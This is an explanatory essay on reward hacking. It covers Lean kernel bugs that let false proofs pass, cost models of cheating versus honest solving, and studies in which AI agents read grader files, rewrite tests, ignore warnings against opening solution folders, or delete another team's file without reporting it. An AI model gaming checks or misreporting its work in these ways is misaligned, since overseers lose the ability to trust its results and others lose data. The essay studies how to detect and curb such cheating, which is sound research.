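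In 2026, Tristan Stérin used AI to search for proofs of False in Lean and in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. In March, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found none in Lean's official kernel.

That result didn't hold for long. On July 22, the Lean team released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* explains that an attacker could use the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in simpler ways, and the bug didn't affect comparator.

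Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture holds that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug, which the Lean team fixed in version 4.32.2 the same day.

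The bug involved user-defined data types. When a definition placed one type inside another, the kernel replaced part of the definition with a simplified copy. The copy omitted any pieces of the original that it didn't use, and the kernel never checked those pieces. Lean's front end did check them, so an attacker had to send the definition straight to the kernel.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that this bug did get past comparator. The sandbox and export step keep malicious programs away from the kernel, but here the exported proof was itself the attack. Comparator passed it to the official kernel, which had the bug.

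VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected by the bug, so it was already in the kernel that Claude Opus 4.6 searched in the spring. Claude did not find it, but Kumar did a few months later.

The Lean team found more bugs as it reviewed the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists the July fixes and about ten new ones. Several of the new fixes only add checks, but at least one repairs another soundness bug, and a proof exploiting that bug could have passed comparator when it used only the official kernel.

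In September, version 4.34.0 closed three more routes to a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes them:

- **Stored comparisons.** The kernel remembers which expressions it has already found to be equal. Because of how it combined these results, its answer could depend on the order of earlier questions. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits from this bug.
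- **A missing rejection.** One check returned "no" when it couldn't determine an answer, although it should have rejected the proof. This let the proof skip a restriction.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean counts how many times a program refers to each object in memory. An attacker could make the counter overflow and start again from zero, which corrupted the object. This took a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

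All three needed deliberately constructed input, so people who check only their own ordinary proofs had little to worry about.

It isn't clear whether kernel bugs are becoming harder or easier to find. They may be becoming harder, since each repair removes a bug that someone was able to find, and an overflowing counter is a fairly unusual flaw. But the searchers were also using newer and stronger models, which kept finding bugs despite the repairs.

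### What a second kernel adds

Before these discoveries, *Lean4Lean* (2024) argued for checking proofs with independently written kernels. It says soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where testing is thin because the developer never considered the error. More tests by the same developer may not catch such a bug, but another developer's kernel may handle the case correctly.

The table shows what would have stopped each of the main bugs.

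| Bug | Repaired in | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious program in the kernel's process | 4.32.1 | Comparator |
| Unchecked piece of a nested type | 4.32.2 | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| Stored comparisons | 4.34.0 | nanoda |
| Missing rejection | 4.34.0 | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| Overflowing counter | 4.34.0 | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's own runtime system, such as nanoda |

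Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, would therefore have stopped most of them. Lean4lean, the kernel described in *Lean4Lean*, shared the July bug because its author had carried over the official kernel's treatment of data types. A second kernel adds little protection where its code is a translation of the first.

Kumar's false disproof also passed an older version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. According to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda checked the piece that the official kernel missed but failed to verify a type name elsewhere. The part of the false proof that the official kernel never inspected was built so that the old nanoda would accept it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out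 that the model had seen Chen's report.

If two kernels have separate bugs, a second kernel raises the exploit cost by roughly the cost of finding the bug in it, because a solver can search for one bug at a time and then combine them. If a bug in one kernel costs $10,000 to find and a bug in the other costs $5,000, passing both costs about $15,000 plus the work of fitting them into one proof. The small probabilities of passing each kernel would multiply only if a cheat had to pass both by luck. A bug that both kernels share, like the missing rejection, costs no more to exploit than with one kernel.

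Developers can at least prevent a known bug from returning in another kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean kernels, now includes one based on the July bug. *Test "nested-unused-param"* gives every kernel the same kind of malformed definition, which the kernel must reject to pass.

### One bug proves every theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it on paper in the 1990s. Hanson's false proof of the theorem is about twenty lines long. Anthropic's Claude produced a real proof in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician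 held a five-year grant for the same job.

The false proof would have been about the same length for any other theorem. Once a solver has a proof of False, cheating takes about the same effort for every theorem, while solving honestly takes more effort as the theorem gets harder.

The work needed to solve a task honestly can vary enormously within one project. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner et al., 2025) settled about 22 million questions of the form "does this algebraic law imply that one?" and checked all the answers in Lean. About 8.2 million of the implications were true, but only 10,657 of those needed a direct proof, because the rest followed from them. Showing that one implication was false, however, took several months and about 4,000 lines of Lean. With a bug in Lean's kernel, faking a proof for the hardest question would have taken no more work than for the easiest.

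The cost of solving new mathematics problems is less certain. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of solving ten long-standing problems at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests that this is the total, which would be about $200 per problem, but Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reads it as $2,000 for each. He also points out that OpenAI doesn't mention how much it spent on problems the model failed to solve.

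The solve cost should include those failures. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems for a later collection and published 719 manuscripts in October, many of them with Lean proofs. If each manuscript solved a different problem and every problem cost the same to attempt, a solution would cost about 5.6 times as much as an attempt. At that rate, the ten earlier results would have cost about $1,100 or $11,000 each, depending on how one reads OpenAI's figure. Writing the proofs in Lean may have cost extra.

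The release notes don't give the cost of finding a kernel bug, but Hulin's discovery suggests that one skilled person with a commercial model can find one. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* estimated that access to a state-of-the-art model costs perhaps $100 a month, so most of the expense may be the person's time. The table applies invented prices, $10,000 for the whole search and $1 for each use of the bug, to three theorems. The second theorem's solve cost is the higher of the two readings of OpenAI's figure.

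| Theorem | Solve cost | Cost ratio if the solver must find the bug | Cost ratio if the solver knows the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine lemma | $2 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Open problem | $2,000 | 5 | 0.0005 |
| Very large formalization | $1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

A solver with only one lemma to prove has no reason to look for a kernel bug, because the search costs more than an honest proof. For the largest theorem, the search costs a hundredth as much as an honest proof. If the solver already knows a bug, cheating is cheaper even for the lemma. By the break-even formula, a solver that must first find a bug would also save money if it used the bug on more than 10,000 such lemmas, which is not many for a training run.

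Stronger solvers won't necessarily improve these ratios, since the July and September discoveries suggest that such solvers also find kernel bugs with less effort. A kernel bug also affects more problems than a flaw in a benchmark's test software, because it works on any theorem, not just a fixed set of tasks.

### How quickly repairs arrive

Lean's developers fix reported problems quickly. The maintainer of SafeVerify published a fix five and a half hours after Hanson's post. The Lean team had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after Gopinathan's report. After Trail of Bits found another bug, the team repaired the more dangerous part in about three hours and the rest within five days.

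These times are measured from the report, and a bug can last for years if nobody reports it. Kumar's file was public for three days before Gopinathan's report, even though a disproof of a famous conjecture is bound to attract attention. A false proof of an unremarkable lemma, among millions in a training run, might never be noticed.

A fix also helps only those who install it. Vamshi and Yang found their hollow proofs in Lean 4.15.0, although version 4.20.0 had fixed the `apply?` bug. Researchers often stay with an old version because Lean and its mathematical library change so quickly that a benchmark can stop compiling within months. Using an old version keeps scores comparable, but every cheat that worked when that version came out still works.

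Proofs have an advantage over most other work that a checker has passed, because anyone who keeps them can check them again. After someone fixes a bug in the kernel, a mathematician can run the whole of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through the new version, and any step that depended on the bug will fail. One repair can therefore expose every false proof that used the bug. But when a model is trained with the checker, the training algorithm has already rewarded the false proofs by the time the developer installs the repair, and checking them again doesn't undo what the model learned.

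## Whether models take the cheaper route

A cost ratio below 1 means that a solver could save work by cheating, but it may not cheat. Researchers have tested whether models do by changing the cost of either cheating or solving honestly while leaving the other alone, and by comparing models and instructions while both costs stay roughly the same.

### Making honest work longer

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek four kinds of data work: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through log files, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. The models could use a command line and Python. In the prompt, Thaman asked them to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring.

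In one task, the agent gets a 50-megabyte log and must list the IDs of all requests that meet certain conditions. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls, each running a command or a piece of code. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead looked through its workspace, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the finished list in two calls. The answer was correct, so the run counts as both a success and a cheat. But o3 cheated in only 13.2% of its runs on the log tasks. It usually did the longer job, though it may not have noticed a shortcut every time.

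Each task also has a hard version, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks, but the shortcuts are meant to be the same. Among honest runs that succeeded, the median number of tool calls rose from 12 to 23. The table shows how often seven of the models cheated.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
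| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, and their average doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. Effort also comes up often in the models' written reasoning. One model that planned to inflate a reported speedup by changing the number of test iterations wrote, "This is simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm." Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of cheating runs included an explicit justification, although a stated reason isn't necessarily the real cause.

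Besides requiring more work, the hard versions contain more decoys, which Thaman elsewhere groups with cached answers as files that an agent might misuse, so they may also have made cheating easier. Their tighter limits make an honest attempt more likely to fail, but the count of tool calls doesn't reflect this because it covers only successes. If the honest solve rate fell from 85% to 60%, for example, the average number of calls per pass, including those in failed attempts, would rise from 14 to 38, a much bigger increase than the one from 12 to 23 for successes alone.

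The samples are small because a single run can cost $5 to $50. Each model attempted ten instances of each kind of task, and the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could easily be due to chance. The main evidence is that the rate rose for all 13 models, which would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of happening if each rate were equally likely to rise or fall. But the models all faced the same hard tasks, so one unintended feature of those tasks could have raised every rate.

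Some of the reported rates are also more precise than the sample sizes seem to allow. With the sample sizes Thaman gives, a single cheat should raise a model's rate for one kind of task by more than a percentage point, yet DeepSeek-V3's four rates are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The smallest rates are best read as "close to zero". The method of detecting cheats looks more reliable. Fixed rules label each run from its log, and a manual check confirmed 47 of 50 cheating labels and found no missed cheats in 50 other runs.

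When Thaman joined several steps into one long job, cheating rose sharply at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check, because the grader uses data the agent never sees. Thaman suspects that this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive. That is plausible, but a longer job also offers more places to cheat. The sample is also small. Each model attempted only five jobs of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps would be about five cheating runs out of 65.

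### Taking the shortcuts away

Thaman then hardened the tasks by removing files the agent didn't need, randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step, and protecting the grader with stricter rules. Each change alone cut the average cheating rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. All four together cut it to 0.8%. If their effects had been independent, the rate would have been 1.3%, so each change seems to stop some cheats that the others miss.

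The average success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Without the index, o3 solved the log task honestly, so in at least that case it had cheated on a task it could do.

But removing a file eliminates a shortcut entirely, so this experiment can't show how cheating responds to gradual changes in the effort a shortcut takes.

### Planted cheats of adjustable difficulty

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied in small steps how hard it was to cheat and how hard it was to solve the task honestly. They placed text versions of well-known games inside a simulated file system and planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the solution or an exploitable bug in the game code. The software records whenever a model opens the file or exploits the bug, so nobody has to judge whether it cheated.

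Roth and colleagues made honest play harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks in Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Cheating became more common with each increase in difficulty across most of the five models and three games.

In Tower of Hanoi, cheating saves more moves as the number of disks grows. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle honestly with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The planted bug allows a larger disk on a smaller one, so a player who exploits it can move every disk except the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and stack the others on top of it. This takes 2n − 1 moves. With three disks, cheating takes 5 moves instead of 7. With seven disks, it takes 13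 instead of 127, so the ratio of cheating moves to honest moves falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

Wordle becomes harder in a different way from Tower of Hanoi. Cutting the number of guesses from six to two makes an honest win unlikely without making a game longer. This lowers p in the formula k/p, whereas making Tower of Hanoi harder raises k.

In a second experiment, Roth and colleagues kept the Wordle task the same but varied how hard the solution file was to access, using six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and the model had to find the key among many decoy folders. Cheating fell as the difficulty rose. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the other levels.

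The results of the two experiments fit the cost explanation in both directions, but with only 10 games per setting in the first and 30 in the second, they establish little beyond the direction of the effect. They also don't show that models weigh effort. A model that never finds the file can't compare the two routes, and a model may take a prompt that gives the file's location as permission to open it.

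Three models also played Wordle in series of ten games and remembered the earlier games. They often needed several games to discover the solution file, but after using it once, a model nearly always used it again. The break-even formula would predict this, since the model no longer has to find the file, but habit would produce the same pattern.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 command-line tasks by putting a folder with the reference solution and the tests in the agent's workspace. Agents again cheated more on harder tasks, with difficulty measured by how long models took to solve each task honestly. But each task had only one level of difficulty, so the harder tasks may also differ from the easier ones in other ways. Cheating often seems not to have been a last resort, since half of the first cheats came in the first quarter of a run, before the agent could have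 learned much about how hard the task was to solve honestly.

### Reports and programs

Tasks can also differ in how much a solver has to build before it can fake a result. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks, without telling them to cheat or warning them not to. The models cheated in 2.9% of runs when the task required a particular working program, and in 30.5% when the task was open-ended and they ran their own experiments and reported the results. In one open-ended task, the agent had to certify a model, and every agent that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

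Task type explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. This is consistent with models taking the route that requires less effort, because putting a favorable number in a report usually takes less work than writing a program that runs correctly. But Huang and colleagues didn't measure the effort of either route. Open-ended research also has looser rules, so a model can more easily break them unintentionally, and the model that labeled the runs can more easily apply a different standard for what counts as cheating.

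In these tasks, cheating typically began late, at a median of 71% of the way through the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify its first sign. An agent can use a folder of answers as soon as it sees one, but it may need several attempts to discover that a scoring rule is weak.

If models stayed honest whenever solving the task took little effort, more capable models should cheat less. The evidence for that is weak. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between cheating and a general measure of ability was 0.11. With a coding benchmark as the measure of ability, it was −0.41, which is in the expected direction, but there are too few models to rely on either number.

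### The same shortcut, different models

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text, and they completed similar shares of Thaman's tasks, 77.8% and 81.2%. On standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The models differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero was reinforcement learning. That training may have made R1-Zero better at spotting shortcuts as well as more willing to use them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to willingness alone.

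Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 73% of the games it played without cheating and o3 won 74%, so honest play was about equally hard for both. Sonnet opened the planted solution in one of 55 three-game series, and o3 opened it in 16. Grok 4.1 Fast won 66% of its honest games and opened the solution in 31 series.

How often a model cheats also depends on the kind of cheat. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited planted bugs in 28% of its series. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of its two-player series but tampered with them in 5.7%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compares four models across benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often with the planted folder and least often on the impossible tasks of ImpossibleBench.

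Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, shows the widest differences between models. It runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and, according to Faisal, repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

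A model that finds the scenarios easy has less reason to cheat, so these rates don't separate its inclination to cheat from the effort that honest work takes. The rates also count behavior other than fooling a checker. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting a large file with one command is quicker than finding out who needs it.

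Other tests show much smaller differences between models. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, the rates ranged only from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The gap between models therefore depends heavily on which models and scenarios the tester chooses.

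### The same shortcut, different instructions

Changing only the prompt gives a cleaner test of a model's inclination to cheat, since the model, the task and the planted cheat stay the same. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* compares five prompts, one with no warning and four with increasingly specific warnings. The table shows how often each model opened or changed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
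|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The last prompt names the folder, which makes the answers easier to find, yet three of the five models never opened the files. Cheating should have increased if it depended only on effort. Kouremetis's strictest warning likewise cut cheating by about three quarters in his cybersecurity tests.

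Some models worked around the instructions. In one run with the general warning, Gemini decided that applying the reference solution was a valid way to solve the problem. GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the folder's contents, had already run the scripts inside it and reasoned that running them might be allowed.

When Zeng and colleagues told Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to cheat on Terminal Bench without help, Gemini was the least successful. But when the task contained a planted cheat that took almost no skill, and nobody asked the models to cheat, Gemini cheated most often of the three. A model can therefore be less skilled at cheating than others but more willing to do it.

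When Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost, cheating barely changed overall, and Claude and Gemini cheated somewhat less. Explicitly forbidding hacks had a larger effect, reducing cheating in every model but not eliminating it.

A simple way to combine cost and inclination is to treat reluctance as an additional cost. Let s be the solve cost, m the cost of using a known cheat, and a the amount of extra work a model will do to avoid cheating. The model cheats if

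m + a < s.

In Thaman's log task, s is 8 tool calls and m is 2. A model with a = 10 stays honest, because m + a is 12, which is more than 8. If the honest work grows to 16 calls, that model cheats, while one with a = 20 still doesn't. This would explain why all 13 models cheated more on harder tasks but still differed widely in how much they cheated. It is a weaker explanation for the effect of a specific prohibition. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 left the forbidden files alone on both easy and hard tasks, which looks more like following a rule than weighing the two totals.

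### Why a low cheating rate doesn't mean a high exploit cost

When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol not to open solutions or tests, it cheated in none of 89 runs. By the formula for a series of failures, its cheating rate under that prompt is probably below 3.3%. The p in k/p, however, is the attack success rate. Using the cheating rate there would imply that a successful cheat takes at least 30 attempts, although the reference solution was in the workspace and copying it takes one command.

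A model that cheats without being asked has to notice the shortcut, decide to use it, and carry it out. Suppose it notices a shortcut 90% of the time, uses 1% of those it notices, and succeeds in 95% of its attempts. It will cheat successfully in about 0.9% of runs. If a new version of the model uses half the shortcuts it notices, the figure rises to 43%, although the checker and the effort needed to cheat haven't changed. A different prompt, or a user who asks the model to cheat, could have the same effect.

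A tester can learn more about how much effort cheating takes from a high cheating rate than from a low one, because a model that often cheats successfully has shown that it can. Gray Swan gave every model the same scenarios. A tester who had tried only GPT-6.2 Astra might have concluded that the scenarios were hard to cheat, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of its runs.

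## How training and sharing lower the cost of a cheat

Training changes the model at every step, so a cost ratio measured before a training run may be badly wrong by the end of it.

Moya and colleagues track this change with two probabilities. When a model that hasn't been told to cheat attempts a random task, p_G is the chance that its answer is correct, and p_H is the chance that its answer is a cheat. Moya and colleagues assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, and it rejects any answer that is neither correct nor a cheat. The odds of a cheat are p_H/p_G. An honest pass takes 1/p_G attempts on average and a cheating pass takes 1/p_H, so if all attempts cost the same, the cost ratio is p_G/p_H, or one divided by the odds. At odds of 4 to 1, a cheating pass takes a quarter as many attempts as an honest one.

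### Two terms that move the odds

Moya and colleagues work with the logarithm of the odds, which rises when cheats gain on correct answers. If training moves in very small steps, the logarithm changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (hack bias + leakage),

where p is the share of answers that the checker accepts.

Hack bias arises because cheats influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. It equals that share multiplied by a measure of how much the parameter changes that favor cheats differ from those that favor correct answers. It is never negative, so it never works against the cheats.

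Leakage is a side effect of learning from correct answers. Suppose most rejected sorting programs crash. A model that learns to write code that runs by training on correct programs will also write more three-entry tables that run. Leakage is positive if the tables gain proportionally more than the sorting routines, and negative if the routines gain more. Negative leakage can outweigh the hack bias.

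At the start of one of their simulations, the checker accepts two thirds of all answers, leakage is −1, and hack bias is four times the cheats' share of accepted answers. Cheats should therefore gain at first only if that share is above 25%, where hack bias outweighs leakage.

| Cheats' share of accepted answers at the start | Hack bias | Leakage | Sum | Correct answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
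| 10% | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 | Became more common |
| 30% | 1.2 | −1 | 0.2 | Became more common, then less common |
| 50% | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 | Became less common |

The tasks and the checker were the same in all three cases. With a 30% share, the cheats became more common from the start, but acceptance at first grew fast enough that correct answers did too.

The factor p(1 − p) approaches zero as the checker accepts nearly everything. At that point training barely changes the odds, so more of it won't bring the correct answers back.

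### From even odds to 44 to 1

Moya and colleagues also tested the theory on a language model. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small open model, had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. For example, if the rules turn 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, the input 121122 becomes 122112122121. The checker tested only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt contained a "hint" that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before that, so the model could cheat by copying it.

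The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers. They then trained it against the checker for 20 rounds of 16 answers each. The table shows averages over five runs on new tasks, and the last four rows are calculated from the percentages above them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
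| Cheats | 39.1% | 97.2% |
| Cheats' share of passes | 56.2% | 97.8% |
| Odds of a cheat | 1.3 to 1 | 44 to 1 |
| Attempts per honest pass | 3.3 | 45 |
| Attempts per cheating pass | 2.6 | 1.03 |
| Cost ratio | 0.78 | 0.023 |

An honest pass took slightly more attempts than a cheating pass at the start and about 44 times as many at the end. Most of the change came from honest passes, which took 14 times as many attempts as before, while the attempts per cheating pass fell by only 60%. A developer who tracked only cheating passes would have missed the larger effect.

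The figure of 44 is rough, because the share of correct answers varied between runs by about as much as its average, but all five runs moved in the same direction. In a second version, with fewer wrong answers in the fine-tuning, the ratio rose from 1.6:1 to roughly 200:1. The researchers had taught the model the cheat beforehand, so the experiment shows how training strengthens a known cheat but doesn't measure the cost of discovering one.

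### Why the record of a run isn't enough

The rise from 69.5% to 99.4% looks like success to a developer who sees only the checker's scores. As mentioned earlier, Moya and colleagues proved that the training record can't expose the cheats. Their proof runs as follows.

Two worlds could differ only in which accepted answers are correct, with all of them correct in the first and some of them cheats in the second. If the same model starts training in both with the same random choices, it receives the same prompt and gives the same answer, and the checker returns the same score. The training algorithm then makes the same update, so every later step is also identical. An alarm based on the training record will go off in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them.

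Knowing that some answers are cheats doesn't solve the problem. In a third world, the second world's cheats are correct answers and its correct answers are cheats. The record is still the same, so any automatic adjustment based on it is too. An adjustment that makes cheats rarer in the second world therefore makes correct answers rarer in the third. This applies to KL penalties and every other method that uses only the model and its scores.

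The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible case. It assumes the monitor knows nothing about the task, whereas a person who knows the replacement rules could recognize a wrong answer by reading it.

### What a few dozen labels can change

Moya and colleagues get the missing knowledge by auditing some of the accepted answers to establish whether they are correct. They use the results to estimate which change to the model's parameters would make cheats more likely, then change the parameters in the opposite direction. If they audit a random quarter of the accepted answers, they count each cheat they find four times to account for cheats in the answers they didn't audit.

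A correction against cheats can also suppress correct answers, since both depend on the same parameters. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Accepted answers are either correct or cheats, so a correction that does not change their total must add as many correct answers as it removes cheats. This is exact only when the steps are very small and the estimates are perfect.

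In the digit task, the correction raised the share of correct answers from 30.5% to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited, which took about 293 labels per run. When only a quarter were audited, which took 72 labels, the share reached 95.2% and cheats fell to 4.4% of answers. The cost ratio was then about 22, compared with 0.023 without audits.

The adjustment for acceptance affected the speed of learning more than the final result. With full audits, the model answered 85.0% of a separate set of prompts correctly after five rounds, compared with 65.6% under a simpler correction that only discouraged cheats. By the end of training, the simpler method was slightly ahead.

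A program supplied the labels in this experiment, which were always right. Real audits may need an expert, and few developers could afford to audit a quarter of the accepted answers in a commercial training run. Random audits would also miss most cheats that are rare when training begins.

### Cheats that work on many tasks

Training doesn't strengthen every cheat. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) start from an idealized form of training that maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty. At its optimum, this training only filters out rejected answers. Two accepted answers to the same prompt get the same reward, so their relative odds stay the same as in the starting model.

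Real training differs from this because training on each prompt changes the same parameters. If a model gives the same wrong answer to many prompts, that answer becomes more likely on all of them each time the checker accepts it, and less likely each time the checker rejects it.

To test how sharing a cheat across problems affects training, researchers trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right product and one wrong answer per problem, so its error rate stayed constant. The researchers varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, cheats made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training, this fraction fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. It rose to 16% on average when all 64 problems shared one, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning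 rate, the fraction rose by 60 percentage points with the shared cheat and still fell with separate ones. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems that shared a cheat no longer made a clear difference.

Reusable cheats already took less effort per task, and these results suggest that training also strengthens them more, which matters when deciding what to repair first. In one test, Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors. Blocking the shared cheat gave an accuracy of 98.7% after training, compared with 90.9% for blocking the separate ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points. The model was tiny, and nobody has yet measured the effect in a full-sized language model.

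### Cheats learned before reinforcement learning

In the TRACE experiments, a loophole that required extra arithmetic still came to dominate the model's answers, but it took longer. A cheat can't become dominant if the model never tries it, though earlier training can remove this obstacle by showing the model how to cheat.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a number puzzle. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). It can edit both the file with the puzzle and the file with the test, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

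The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to prepare training data. Because the test was flawed, these included fewer than 200 cheats (about 1.2%), which o4-mini had used without being asked.

Without this data, six of eight small open models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on it, those six still almost never cheated at first, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90% in the reinforcement learning that followed. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of its answers when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85.0% when it chose partly at random. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, so the data doesn't have this effect on every model.

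In effect, o4-mini had done the work of discovering the cheat for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' cheating methods support this reading. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which discovered cheating during reinforcement learning without examples, changed the target instead. Rewriting the test also works on every puzzle, so Li, Pandey and Chen would expect training to strengthen it.

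The proportion of cheats in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% after training on the original data, but rose to about 80% with a smaller set of 2,000 examples, 100 of them cheats. Doubling or quadrupling the number of cheats in the smaller set only made the rate rise sooner.

The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, cheats made up 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passes before any of this training and 41% afterward. There the models copied expected answers from the visible tests, a different method from the one in the examples. Training may therefore have made them more willing to cheat as well as better at one particular cheat. (A language model identified the cheats, and its agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.)

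Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning. Cheating then stayed near zero during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tested. Removing the cheats requires an exact check of every example, but only once. A strict instruction not to tamper with the tests also suppressed cheating, but the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

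### Cheats passed between agents

Agents can also learn a cheat from each other while they work, with no further training. The break-even formula gives the same result whether one agent uses a cheat on 300 tasks or 300 agents use it on one task each, as long as sharing it costs nothing. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the $600 discovery cost comes to $2 per task either way.

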